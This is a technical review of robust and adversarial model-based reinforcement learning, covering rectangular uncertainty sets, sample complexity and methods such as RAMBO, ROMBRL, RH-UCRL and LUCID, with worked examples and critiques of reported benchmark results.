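Dynamic programming works because rectangularity turns the adversary's task into an ordinary Markov decision process. Grand-Clément fixes the learner's policy, then treats each possible set of next-state distributions as one of the adversary's actions and the learner's reward as the adversary's loss. The adversary chooses separately in each state, as an ordinary policy does, so the usual algorithms for finding the best policy can also find the worst transitions. The Error-MDP of Dann and colleagues simplifies the adversary's task in a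 similar way, but its adversary chooses the robot's actions and receives the model's error as its reward.

### The cost of independence

An uncertain physical parameter often affects many states at once. Suppose a robot with unknown wheel friction crosses two surfaces on its way to a goal. With low friction, the first surface is worth 10 and the second 4, and with high friction these values are swapped. The trip is worth 14 in both cases, and also at every friction level in between if both values change linearly with friction. A rectangular adversary can choose high friction on the first surface and low friction on the second, so the trip's worst-case value is $4+4=8$.

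The value of 8 is a valid lower bound because the rectangular set contains every transition function that a single friction level could produce. Planning with this bound can still lead to a bad decision. If another route is certain to be worth 12, the robust planner takes it and gets 2 less than the first route would have given, whatever the friction is.

Keeping the link between states makes the problem much harder. Wiesemann and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, and *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that it remains so even when the sets are convex. Grand-Clément shows that even evaluating a fixed policy is hard, using a proof in which the learner has no choices.

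His proof uses a network of one-way roads between towns. The learner gets a reward of 1 for each visit to the starting town, and the adversary chooses the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads out of each town must add up to 1, and so must those of the roads into it, so the adversary can't choose each town's probabilities independently. To keep the reward low, the adversary delays each return to the starting town for as long as possible. The lowest conceivable value with $n$ towns is $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, or about 2.9 for four towns at $\gamma=0.9$. The adversary can attain it only if some tour visits every town exactly once before returning. Deciding whether such a tour exists is a well-known NP-hard problem.

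Links between states can also make the best policy depend on where the learner starts. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the same unknown probability governs two states. A learner that always starts in the second state should always take the first action there. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it should take that action only half the time.

A robust MDP with rectangular transitions can still be hard to solve if another part of the problem links the states. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard when the transitions are state-action rectangular but the set of possible costs is not. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising the worst-case policy regret is also NP-hard with state-action rectangular transitions. Regret compares a policy with the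 best policy, which depends on the whole transition function, so the problem no longer separates by state.

The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) describes two compromises. One, k-rectangularity, limits how many deviations the adversary can make. The other, r-rectangularity, assumes that the underlying factors are independent but lets several states share a factor. If friction were a shared factor, the adversary would have to use the same level on both surfaces, and the trip's value would stay at 14.

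### How much data robust learning needs

A learner usually has to estimate the nominal model from data. Chi and colleagues report how many samples it needs to find a policy whose worst-case value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, if it can sample any state-action pair. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a total variation radius of $\sigma$, the number is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

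$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

For ordinary learning, the denominator is $(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.2$, robust learning therefore needs about a twentieth as many samples. One reason is that the adversary can send the learner to the worst state with probability $\sigma$ at every step, so the robust values of two states differ by at most $1/\sigma$, which is 5 here. Ordinary values can differ by up to 100. An error of 1 is a fifth of the robust range but a hundredth of the ordinary range, so the same $\varepsilon$ is easier for the robust learner to reach.

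The choice of divergence affects how many samples robust learning needs. According to Chi and colleagues, robust learning with a chi-squared ball can require many more samples than ordinary learning at some radii. They describe the exact sample requirements for most kinds of set as an open question.

Robust learning is much harder when the learner has to collect data by running policies. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a good state, where the reward is 1 per step, and a bad state, where it is 0. In training, a learner that starts in the good state always stays there. In deployment, the adversary can move it to the bad state, where one of two actions is more likely to lead back. The learner can't tell which action that is because it never visited the bad state in training.

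Suppose the radius is 0.2 and the two actions lead back with nominal probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. In the three-step task that Lu and colleagues use, the loss from choosing the wrong action is $0.2\times(0.9-0.5)=0.08$ per episode. A learner that guesses has an even chance of losing 80 over 1,000 episodes, and more training does not improve its chances. Lu and colleagues call this the curse of support shift. It persists even if training can reach the bad state, when the probability of reaching it is exponentially small in the length of the task. They also report an error in an earlier proof that online learning is possible when training can reach every state.

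Learning becomes feasible again if the worst state has a robust value of zero, as when a fallen robot earns no reward and cannot get up. The learner then needs no data from that state, because no action there matters. Lu and colleagues prove that, in this case, the total variation backup with radius $\rho$ equals $1-\rho$ times the backup under a weaker adversary. This adversary can raise an outcome's probability by a factor of at most $1/(1-\rho)$, so it cannot add outcomes that never occur in training. In the backup example, it raises the probability of the bad state from 0.3 to 0.375, which gives a value of 6.25. Multiplying by $1-\rho=0.8$ gives the total variation backup of 5.

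Their algorithm is pessimistic about changes in the environment but optimistic about missing data, because it adds a bonus to the value of state-action pairs it has seldom tried. It also needs fewer episodes as the radius grows. They apply the theory to a shop that reorders stock while demand changes. In this example, an emergency state that ends normal operation satisfies the zero-value condition.

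In *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, Zhou and Wei (2026) face the same mismatch in two-player games. The data come from play under the nominal transitions, but Zhou and Wei measure regret under the worst-case transitions, so their guarantees need explicit coverage conditions to connect the two.

### From small tables to continuous control

Exact robust dynamic programming stores a value for every state, so methods for robots have to approximate it. In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced an early approach, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains a second agent to disturb the first. Later methods rely more directly on the robust Bellman equation.

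*DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) builds a KL ball into soft actor-critic (SAC), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Dann and colleagues used for exploration. The method learns from a fixed dataset. Cui and colleagues train a network to predict a parameter in the backup's dual formula for all state-action pairs at once, rather than optimising it separately for each pair. This took less than 2% as long as the separate optimisations, with similar robustness.

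The dual formula also contains the logarithm of an average over next states. In a continuous space, the data usually contain only one next state for each state-action pair, so the average has one term and the formula returns the value of that state with no pessimism. Cui and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder, a network that generates samples like its training data, to produce several possible next states.

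In a simulated lunar landing with engine power changed by 20%, DR-SAC averaged a reward of 240, while the other methods were below 180. Its advantage was much smaller under some changes to a simulated running robot, where it stayed above 6,300 while SAC fell below 5,950. The paper's headline result, a reward 9.8 times that of SAC, comes from the landing task with power reduced by 30%. Such ratios are not very informative when rewards can be negative, because adding a constant to every reward would change them. Training DR-SAC for the landing task took 36 minutes, compared with 16 for SAC and 238 for RFQI, an earlier robust method.

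These tests only partly match the theory. Cui and colleagues prove convergence only for a finite number of actions, but their tests use continuous actions. Several of the simulators are also deterministic, so their true next-state distribution puts all its probability on one state. A KL ball of any radius around such a distribution contains only that distribution, so it excludes the dynamics of a pendulum with a different length. Any pessimism in these tasks must come from the spread of the autoencoder's samples, which partly reflects how well the autoencoder was trained.

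In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) vary the dynamics by using a set of simulators with different physical parameters. Their method, RAPO, has two adversaries. The first gives more weight to simulators in which the current policy does badly. The second reweights sampled next states in proportion to $e^{-\eta V(s')}$, where a network predicts the parameter $\eta$ for each situation. In the backup example, $\eta=0.085$ changes the probabilities from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5. Using the worst of ten equally likely samples corresponds to a KL radius of $\log 10$, or 2.3, which is far more pessimistic.

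RAPO was tested on a simulated drone carrying a load on a cable. The new conditions in the table had a heavier load, a longer cable and disturbances up to twice as strong as in training. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and domain randomisation trains it on randomly varied simulators. EPOpt trains on the simulators where the policy does worst. Errors are in centimetres and exclude episodes that ended in a crash.

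| Method | Crashes, new conditions | Tracking error, new conditions | Tracking error, training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO's tracking error was a third lower than that of the best alternative, with almost no loss under training conditions. The crash rates are harder to interpret because Kim and Sreenath say they are based on 20 episodes, which cannot produce a rate of 12% or 16%. If RAPO did complete 20 episodes without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14%. On a simulated walking robot, removing either adversary made the policy less robust, and removing both made it the least robust.

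Each simulator in RAPO has one friction level, but the method does not fully preserve this consistency across states. Its second adversary reweights samples from all the simulators separately at each state, so it can favour high friction on one surface and low friction on another. Kim and Sreenath describe their tests, which keep most physical parameters fixed throughout an episode, as weaker than what a rectangular adversary can do.

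A Wasserstein ball can include a pendulum of a slightly different length because it allows the next state to move a short distance. If the value changes by 1 per centimetre and the radius is 2 cm, the backup falls by at most 2. The adversary moves only the outcome, so the earlier problem of finding a new outcome for a moved training record doesn't arise.

Policy gradient methods are hard to apply here because the worst transitions change with the policy. Suppose the adversary can send a robot to either of two states, which are worth $x$ and $1-x$ under a policy with parameter $x$. The worst-case value is the smaller of the two. Its slope changes from $1$ to $-1$ at $x=0.5$, so it has no gradient at its peak. Hafsi and colleagues derive a separate rate of change for each direction by finding which of the current worst-case distributions determines the rate in that direction. For finite problems,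 this gives an algorithm that never lowers the worst-case value. They report that its policies closely matched exact solutions on small problems, and they tested a neural network version on one continuous control task.

### Comparing the assumptions

The table compares what robust policy training and minimax model training assume.

| Subject | Robust policy training | Minimax model training |
|---|---|---|
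| Truth | The real transitions lie in the uncertainty set | Some candidate model has a small error under every policy |
| Data | The data cover states that the worst transitions reach | The data cover states that any policy reaches in the real environment |
| Independence | The adversary chooses transitions separately at each state | Errors at different states can be linked |
| Observation | The state contains all relevant information | The state contains all relevant information |
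| Timing | The adversary chooses transitions after seeing the policy | The adversary chooses a policy after seeing the model, and the environment stays the same |

If the real transitions are outside the uncertainty set, the robust guarantee can fail without the planner's calculation showing it. In the backup example, if the real probability of reaching the state worth 10 is 0.4, the real value is 4, which is below the guaranteed 5. The bounds for minimax model training, however, still hold when no candidate model is exactly right, but with a larger error. In the three-action example, the learner can measure the minimax model's worst error of 0.4 if it has data on both gambles and the adversary finds the worst policy.

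Minimax training limits a model's average error over the state-action pairs each policy visits, but a robust planner with a rectangular uncertainty set requires a limit at every pair. The worst average error from training can therefore be too small to use as the planner's radius. For example, if no policy spends more than 1% of its time at some pair, an error of 0.8 there adds at most 0.008 to any policy's average. A radius of 0.008 would exclude the real transition probabilities at that pair. Some offline methods avoid choosing a fixed radius by learning the uncertainty set from the data.

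Both approaches fail where relevant data are missing, but they need different data. Minimax training ignores states that no policy can reach in the real environment, because those states have no weight in any occupancy measure. Robust training may need data on such states because the deployment environment could lead there, as in the example of Lu and colleagues. But some guarantees for robust planners require only data relevant to one good policy, while minimax training generally needs data for every policy in $\Pi$.

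Robust planning needs independence between states for efficient computation. If this assumption is false, the result is usually still a valid lower bound but can be too low, as with the value of 8 for a trip worth 14. By contrast, links between errors, such as those from a shared success probability, are one reason to use minimax training. The adversary's choices are independent across states if $\Pi$ contains every policy, but not if its policies are neural networks that share weights between states.

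Hidden information undermines both approaches. Suppose a robot pushes boxes that may be empty or full, and the recorded state doesn't show which. A push always moves an empty box and never moves a full one. If 90% of the boxes are empty on the behaviour policy's shelf but only 10% are empty on a new policy's shelf, the same recorded state and action move the box with probability 0.9 under one policy and 0.1 under the other. No single prediction is right for both. Density ratios over recorded states and actions cannot correct this, because the policies differ in the contents of the boxes, which aren't recorded.

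Even if a robust planner's uncertainty set contains every probability from 0.1 to 0.9, its guarantee is wrong for repeated pushes. Using a chance of at least 0.1 on each push, the planner calculates that ten pushes will move a box at least 65% of the time. On the new shelf, ten pushes move a box only 10% of the time, because a full box never moves. Sensor noise raises a related problem. Kim and Sreenath point out that it fits a model with hidden states better than a rectangular robust MDP, so DR-SAC's theory does not cover its good results with noisy observations.

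Whether memory helps depends on when the adversary chooses. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions, and the adversary decides which one leads to a reward of 1 and which to nothing. If the adversary's choice is permanent, the learner can try an action once, remember the result and choose correctly from then on. At $\gamma=0.9$, this gives a worst-case value of 4.29, against 2.37 for the best policy without memory. If the adversary can choose again at every visit, the best worst-case value is 2.37 even with memory. A planner that assumes a changing environment will therefore undervalue experiments that reveal a fixed property, such as the friction of a robot's wheels.

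In minimax model training, the adversary moves after the learner has fixed the model, as a planner will, but the environment does not change. A driving model trained this way on summer roads could predict well for every policy in summer and still be wrong on ice. A robust policy would have a guarantee on ice only if the designer had made the uncertainty set large enough to include icy roads.

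## Training the model to oppose the policy

A robust planner needs an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$. A learner with only a fixed dataset can build this set from every model that fits the data almost as well as the best-fitting one. The learner then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over $\mathcal U$.

This approach trains a dynamics model to reproduce the recorded transitions while making the current policy's return as low as possible. The model has little freedom to lower the return in regions with many records, but it can predict the worst outcomes where there are none, so the policy learns to avoid those regions.

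When the three-action example includes no trial of B, an ordinary model can assign B any success probability, so the planner may choose the wrong action. The adversarial model assigns B a success probability of 0, and the planner chooses A. MOReL avoids such mistakes by using ensemble disagreement, but the adversarial method does not require an estimate of the model's uncertainty.

### A model that is wrong on purpose

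Minimax model training is meant to produce one simulator that is accurate for every policy in $\Pi$, while an adversarial model has to be accurate only where the data require it. The adversarial model gives B a success probability of 0 whether the real probability is 0.1 or 0.9, so it cannot show whether B is worth trying. It is also unreliable for evaluating other policies, because any policy that leaves the data gets a low value regardless of its real return.

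The model's errors also depend on the reward. If the reward is high in high-numbered states, the adversarial model predicts that unrecorded actions lead to low-numbered states. A policy trained in the same model for a task that rewards low-numbered states would favor those actions, exploiting the errors that protected the original policy.

The model gives useful information about the policy it opposes. As in any robust MDP, the policy's worst-case value is a lower bound on its real value if $\mathcal U$ contains the real transitions. But gradient descent may stop before it finds the worst model, and the policy's value under the model it finds can then be higher than the real value.

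### RAMBO

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, turned this game into a practical algorithm. (Rigter later worked on WAKER, the method for choosing which environments to explore.) If $\hat P_{\text{ML}}$ is the maximum likelihood model, their uncertainty set is

$$\mathcal U=\Big\{\hat P:\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\hat P_{\text{ML}}(\cdot\mid s,a),\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)^2\big]\le\xi\Big\}.$$

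The limit $\xi$ applies to an average over the data, so the adversary can use the whole allowance on a few state-action pairs. The set is therefore not rectangular, and robust dynamic programming cannot find the worst model in it.

The theoretical guarantee is from earlier work by Masatoshi Uehara and Wen Sun. It bounds how much better any comparison policy can be than the solution of the game. The bound grows with the square root of a coverage term, which is at most the comparison policy's largest density ratio. The data therefore need to cover only one good policy. Even if B was never tried, the learned policy is still guaranteed to be nearly as good as always choosing A, given enough data.

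To lower the policy's value, RAMBO changes the model's parameters $\phi$ using a gradient like the one that other algorithms use to improve a policy. Leaving out the learned reward, it is

$$\nabla_\phi V_\pi(\hat P_\phi)=\mathbb E\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\phi\log\hat P_\phi(s'\mid s,a)\Big],$$

where the expectation runs over the discounted visits of the policy in the model, $V(s')$ is the value of the next state and $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The bracket is positive if the outcome was better than average. Descending the gradient makes such outcomes less likely and bad ones more likely. All the samples come from the model, so this step needs no real data.

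On its own, this step would make the model predict disaster everywhere. Rigter and colleagues therefore add the ordinary log loss, which replaces the limit on total variation:

$$\mathcal L_\phi=\lambda V_\pi(\hat P_\phi)-\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[\log\hat P_\phi(s'\mid s,a)\big].$$

A simple example shows how the two terms interact. Suppose a policy takes a certain action once per trajectory, and in the dataset this action leads to a state worth 10 in 70% of its records and a state worth 0 in the rest. With $\lambda=0.0003$, the weight used in most of the benchmark tests, the model gives the good state a probability of 0.699 if all the records in the dataset are of this action, 0.63 if 1% are, 0.21 if 0.1% are, and 0 if none are. (RAMBO rescales the values during training, so the actual numbers would differ.) The model thus becomes gradually more pessimistic as the action's share of the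 dataset falls. Because its pessimism depends on this share rather than the number of records, ten times as much data in the same proportions would leave it just as pessimistic unless the experimenter lowered $\lambda$.

The algorithm first fits seven networks by maximum likelihood and keeps the best five. It then repeats these steps:

1. Generate short trajectories of two or five steps in the model, starting from recorded states.
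2. Improve the policy with SAC, using equal amounts of recorded and generated data.
3. Update all five networks to reduce $\mathcal L_\phi$.

Rigter and colleagues illustrate the effect with a one-dimensional example. Actions range from −1 to 1, the reward equals the state, and the next state depends only on the action. The dataset contains only actions between −0.3 and 0.3, of which 0.3 leads to the best states. The maximum likelihood model extrapolates and predicts the best outcome for an action near 1, which the policy then chooses. After 15 rounds of RAMBO, the model still fits the data but predicts low-value states for actions outside the dataset's range, so the policy settles near 0.3. The model would have made much the same predictions even if an action of 1 had really been the best.

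A similar example compares RAMBO with COMBO, a method that lowers the value estimates of unfamiliar actions from the start. The best recorded action has an average reward of 1.5. Over 20 runs, RAMBO's policies averaged 1.49 and COMBO's 1.41. COMBO's low early estimates create separate peaks in the estimated values, and gradient ascent can stop at a lower one. RAMBO's estimates start too high and fall as the model changes, which gives the policy time to reach the best peak.

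### What the adversary contributed

In 2022, RAMBO had the highest total score of the methods compared on D4RL, a standard benchmark with fixed datasets. The main tests use three simulated robots with four datasets each, and scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. RAMBO averaged 68.9 over these twelve tasks, and the next best method, MOReL, averaged 64.4. Without the adversary, RAMBO's average fell to 57.9. On six maze tasks, RAMBO averaged 11, while IQL, a method without a dynamics model, averaged 63.

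The comparison with and without the adversary is less clear than these averages suggest. Rigter and colleagues tried three settings on each task and reported the best, and one of the settings had no adversary. That setting won on four of the twelve tasks. Their full results allow a more even comparison, in which both versions use trajectories of five steps on every task:

| Robot | Average score without adversary | Average score with adversary |
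|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 68.3 | 69.6 |
| Hopper | 44.2 | 72.7 |
| Walker2D | 58.6 | 42.7 |
| All twelve tasks | 57.0 | 61.7 |

The adversary raised scores greatly on Hopper, barely changed them on HalfCheetah and lowered them on Walker2D. The gain over all tasks was 4.7 points instead of 11.

### ROMBRL

*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, in its version of February 2026, proposes a successor called ROMBRL. It plays the same game with a different uncertainty set, which contains the models whose average KL divergence from the maximum likelihood model is at most $\varepsilon$ on the recorded pairs:

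$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat P_{\text{ML}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the set contains the real transition function with probability at least $1-\delta/2$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the best policy for this game falls short of any comparison policy by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{C}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{4\varepsilon+c\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal U|/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{\log(2|\mathcal U|/\delta)}{N}\right)}.$$

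Here $C$ is the same kind of coverage term as in RAMBO's guarantee, $N$ is the number of records, $|\mathcal U|$ is the number of models in the set, and $c$ is a constant. More data shrinks the second part, but the first part remains unless $\varepsilon$ also shrinks.

The experiments used $\varepsilon=10$ except in a test of its effect. At $\gamma=0.99$, with perfect coverage and unlimited data, this makes the bound about 63,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy's value can exceed 100, and the bound falls below 100 only when $\varepsilon$ is less than 0.000025. A radius of 10 is also large in itself, because it allows the mean of a normally distributed prediction to move by about 4.5 standard deviations at every recorded pair.

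The paper also derives a radius for models of this kind, chosen so that the uncertainty set should contain the true dynamics. The radius is proportional to the number of distinct state-action pairs divided by the number of records, and its derivation assumes that the number of records at each pair goes to infinity. In a continuous space, almost every recorded pair is distinct, so the assumption fails and the ratio stays close to 1 however much data the learner has.

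### Anticipating the model's reply

RAMBO improves the policy as if the model would stay the same, and then changes the model. ROMBRL makes the policy the leader and the model the follower, and it uses the leader's full gradient. With $J$ for the policy's return in the model, $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $L$ for the model's objective, the policy update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\Big[\nabla_\theta J-\big(\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L\big)^{\!\top} H\,\nabla_\phi J\Big],\qquad L=J+\lambda\big(\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[\mathrm{KL}]-\varepsilon\big).$$

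The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second estimates how the model will react to a change in the policy and how much that reaction will reduce the policy's return. The matrix $H$ is the inverse of the curvature of $L$ in the model's parameters, with a correction because $\lambda$ also changes during training. Computing this inverse directly would be far too slow for a neural network, so ROMBRL approximates the curvature with products of sampled gradients, which keeps the amount of computation proportional to the number of parameters. A training round took 32 milliseconds with ROMBRL and 28 with RAMBO.

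A policy can get a higher return by anticipating how the model will respond to it. Suppose the policy relies on an uncertain action to a degree $x$, and the model predicts a payoff of $1+m$ for that action, where $m$ is the model's departure from the data. The return is $x(1+m)$. The model minimises this return plus a penalty of $m^2/2$, so its best response is $m=-x$. If the policy and the model update separately, the policy raises $x$ as long as the payoff is positive, and they settle at $x=1$ and $m=-1$ with a return of 0. A policy that anticipates the response maximises $x(1-x)$ instead, so it chooses $x=0.5$ and gets a return of 0.25.

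The advantage in this example comes from the penalty. If the model instead has a hard limit of $m\ge-0.5$, its best reply is $-0.5$ for every positive $x$, so the policy has no change to anticipate. The advantage also disappears for any fixed uncertainty set with a single worst model because, by the envelope theorem, small shifts in the worst model have no first-order effect on the worst-case return. ROMBRL treats $\varepsilon$ as a hard limit, so its second-order term can affect training only until the model reaches its best reply, after which the term is zero.

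The ablation compared three policy updates on one task, Walker2D with medium-quality data. Updating the policy and model separately gave the lowest return. Anticipating the model under a fixed penalty helped slightly, and the full update, which also accounts for changes in $\lambda$, helped much more. The paper concludes that the policy has to anticipate "boundary adjustments" of the uncertainty set. But the boundary in the objective is fixed, so the benefit probably comes from how anticipation affects training before the model has caught up with the policy. Giving the separate-update version more model updates per policy update would test this explanation.

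The relative learning speed of the policy and the model mattered, as in earlier leader–follower experiments. On a Hopper task, the score collapsed to about 3 when the policy's learning rate was as high as the model's.

### Tests with random noise

During testing, the main experiments added a random error to the change in every state variable at each simulator step. The error had mean zero and a standard deviation of 5% of that change. The table gives average D4RL scores, and the nine tasks in the last two columns exclude the datasets from random policies. MOBILE lowers the predicted reward where predictions from an ensemble of models differ, and EDAC does not use a dynamics model.

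| Method | Twelve tasks, noise | Nine tasks, noise | Nine tasks, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 77.7 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| MOBILE | 70.7 | 85.3 | 95.9 |
| RAMBO | 55.8 | 66.0 | 82.7 |
| EDAC | 53.7 | 68.3 | 93.0 |

ROMBRL's score did not drop when noise was added, but without noise it scored about three points below MOBILE. The results come from three seeds per task, although an appendix mentions five. The noise was random and averaged out over time. It was not chosen to exploit a policy's weaknesses, so the tests do not measure the worst-case return that ROMBRL maximises. Tests with a heavier leg, or with a disturbance trained against each policy, would come closer to measuring it.

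About two thirds of ROMBRL's lead over RAMBO came from Walker2D, where RAMBO's adversary had already lowered its scores in 2022. The two methods also use different policy optimisers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the leader–follower update.

A second set of tests involved controlling tokamaks, which confine hot plasma for nuclear fusion. The policies had to make three plasma measurements follow target curves in a simulator made from an ensemble of networks trained on data from a real machine. ROMBRL's average tracking error was 47, compared with 68 for the next best method and 168 for RAMBO, though EDAC did better than ROMBRL on one of the three measurements. No method's settings were tuned for these tasks, which may have hurt some methods more than others.

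### Choosing the worst member of an ensemble

The adversary can also choose among several models without changing them. REAL, the method in *REAL Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, 2022), trains three networks on the dynamics in the ordinary way. The adversary sees the state and the action and chooses which network will predict the next state. If the networks predict states worth 5, 7 and 9, it chooses the one whose state is worth 5, while an ordinary ensemble method that picks a network at random would average 7. Foffano reports that the resulting policies coped better with model errors on small tasks such as balancing a pole.

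A larger ensemble makes the worst case more pessimistic, as a larger radius does for an uncertainty set. If the predicted values follow a normal distribution, the worst of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of ten is 1.54 below. Like other ensemble methods, REAL is vulnerable to mistakes that all the networks share, whereas RAMBO's adversary can move the predictions away from such mistakes. REAL's adversary chooses separately at each step, as a rectangular adversary does.

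### Combining optimism and pessimism

A learner that can collect new data faces a conflict. Pessimism keeps it away from unfamiliar actions, including the ones it needs to try. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, resolve this by giving the two players different beliefs. In their method, RH-UCRL, an agent controls the robot, and an adversary controls a disturbance such as a force on its body or the friction of the road. Both use the same model, which predicts the next state as

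$$\mu(s,a,\bar a)+\beta\,\eta\,\sigma(s,a,\bar a),\qquad -1\le\eta\le1,$$

where $\bar a$ is the disturbance, $\mu$ is the average prediction and $\sigma$ measures the uncertainty due to missing data. The agent picks its policy as if $\eta$ always took the value best for it. The adversary then picks the disturbance as if $\eta$ always took the value worst for the agent. If the model predicts that a push moves a box $10\pm2$ cm and farther is better, the agent plans for 12 cm and the adversary for 8 cm.

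The learner runs both policies in the real environment and retrains the model on the new data. If the agent's predictions were too optimistic, retraining corrects them and narrows the range. At the end, the learner keeps the policy with the highest pessimistic value. Curi and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the best robust policy goes to zero if the uncertainty estimates are reliable and the model is easy enough to learn. However, their bound grows exponentially with the length of an episode. The method also requires a real environment in which the learner can produce the disturbances, such as a test track with icy sections.

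RH-UCRL was tested on six simulated robots. After training, each policy was frozen and a new adversary was trained against it for 200 episodes, which tests worst-case performance much better than random noise does. RH-UCRL had the best worst-case returns overall, and it was the only method whose policy could still balance an inverted pendulum. Versions of RH-UCRL in which only the agent explored, or neither player did, were less robust.

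### Disturbances in a latent space

An engineer can describe a disturbance to a robot arm as a force in newtons, but a world model that works from camera images compresses those images into a latent state, a list of numbers without individual physical meanings. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The egg may flip over if the spatula has little oil on it. The model has no variable for oil, but its predicted distribution can still include both outcomes, the egg flipping and the egg not flipping.

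LUCID trains a network to shift a learned model's distribution over latent states towards bad outcomes. One constraint limits the KL divergence between the shifted distribution and the original. Even so, the learned model may give high probability to latent states that correspond to no possible scene, so a second constraint excludes states unlike those in the training data.

Seo and Bajcsy set both limits by conformal prediction, which calibrates them on held-out data. For the KL limit, they find the largest divergence between predicted and observed latent states in each held-out trajectory, then choose a limit that 99% of the trajectories stay within. A new trajectory from the same source will stay within it with at least 99% probability. This is more principled than a fixed radius of 10, but the guarantee doesn't cover the trajectories a robust policy produces if they differ from the recorded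 ones.

The first test used a simulated car that must avoid a circular area while unobserved disturbances push it sideways, forwards or backwards. The true set of unsafe states is known, so the table can show both false alarms (safe states that a method classified as unsafe) and missed dangers (unsafe states that it classified as safe). The last column gives the share of 1,000 test runs in which the car entered the area.

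| Method | False alarms | Missed dangers | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictions | 0.0% | 33.7% | 21.8% |
| Worst of ten samples | 16.2% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 2.8% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| LUCID | 2.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |

LUCID had the fewest failures and one seventh as many false alarms as the method that used the worst of ten samples. When the disturbance instead reversed the steering at random, the two methods classified states about equally well, but LUCID still had fewer failures. On a real robot arm, a safety filter based on LUCID reduced failures from 44% to 13%. Using it to choose among proposed movements raised the success rate from 35% to 70%.

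### The charge of excessive caution

All these methods are usually criticised for preparing the learner for situations that will never occur. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2023) warns that robust optimisation can sacrifice performance in most cases to improve it in a very unlikely one. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) write that an adversary may create an environment in which no policy can succeed, so the learner gets no useful feedback.

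A method can score poorly for reasons other than excessive caution. RAMBO's poor results on Walker2D look more like a product of unstable training, although the ROMBRL paper describes RAMBO as over-conservative. Rigter and colleagues report an index that adds the average estimated value to its variance late in training. With five-step trajectories on one Walker2D dataset, the index was 259 without the adversary and over four million with it. False alarms, as in the car test, measure caution more directly than scores do.

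Some results contradict the objection. Curi and colleagues found that policies trained with RH-UCRL often did better than non-robust ones even without a disturbance. They attribute this to exploration, since the adversary pushes the robot into situations it would not otherwise encounter. That benefit isn't available with a fixed dataset, where ROMBRL scored three points lower than MOBILE without noise. The gap suggests a modest loss in performance from robust training, though the two methods differ in other ways. The loss also depends on the radius $\varepsilon$. On a Hopper task, a small radius was sufficient with 5% noise, but 20% noise required a larger one.

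Huang and colleagues change the adversary's objective to favour environments that are "challenging yet solvable". Their adversary is rewarded when the learner does badly and when the best possible policy would do well. If these two terms have equal weight, it maximises policy regret, the gap between the best policy's score and the learner's. Suppose every policy gets 0 in one environment, while in another the learner gets 3 and the best policy gets 10. An ordinary adversary chooses the first environment, but one that maximises regret chooses the second, where the learner can improve. *Robust Offline Learning via Adversarial World Models* applies a similar idea to world models trained on fixed datasets, and reports strong performance in a range of environments.

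With a fixed dataset, however, minimizing regret can weaken the protection that pessimism provides. In the example where the dataset has no trials of B, a planner that always chooses A has a regret of 0.28 if B always succeeds, and a planner that always chooses B has a regret of 0.72 if B always fails. Choosing B 28% of the time minimizes the worst-case regret. Since B actually succeeds one time in ten, this policy earns 0.55 on average, while the pessimistic planner earns 0.72.

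Rigter proposes risk-sensitive objectives as an alternative. These account for how likely each bad outcome is. Suppose B's success probability is either 0.1 or 0.9. Avoiding B raises the chance of success by 0.62 in the first case and lowers it by 0.18 in the second. A planner that maximises expected reward should therefore try B only if it assigns the second case a probability above 77.5%, and a risk-averse planner should require a higher probability. This probability can't be estimated from records with no trials of B, so it has to come from prior knowledge.
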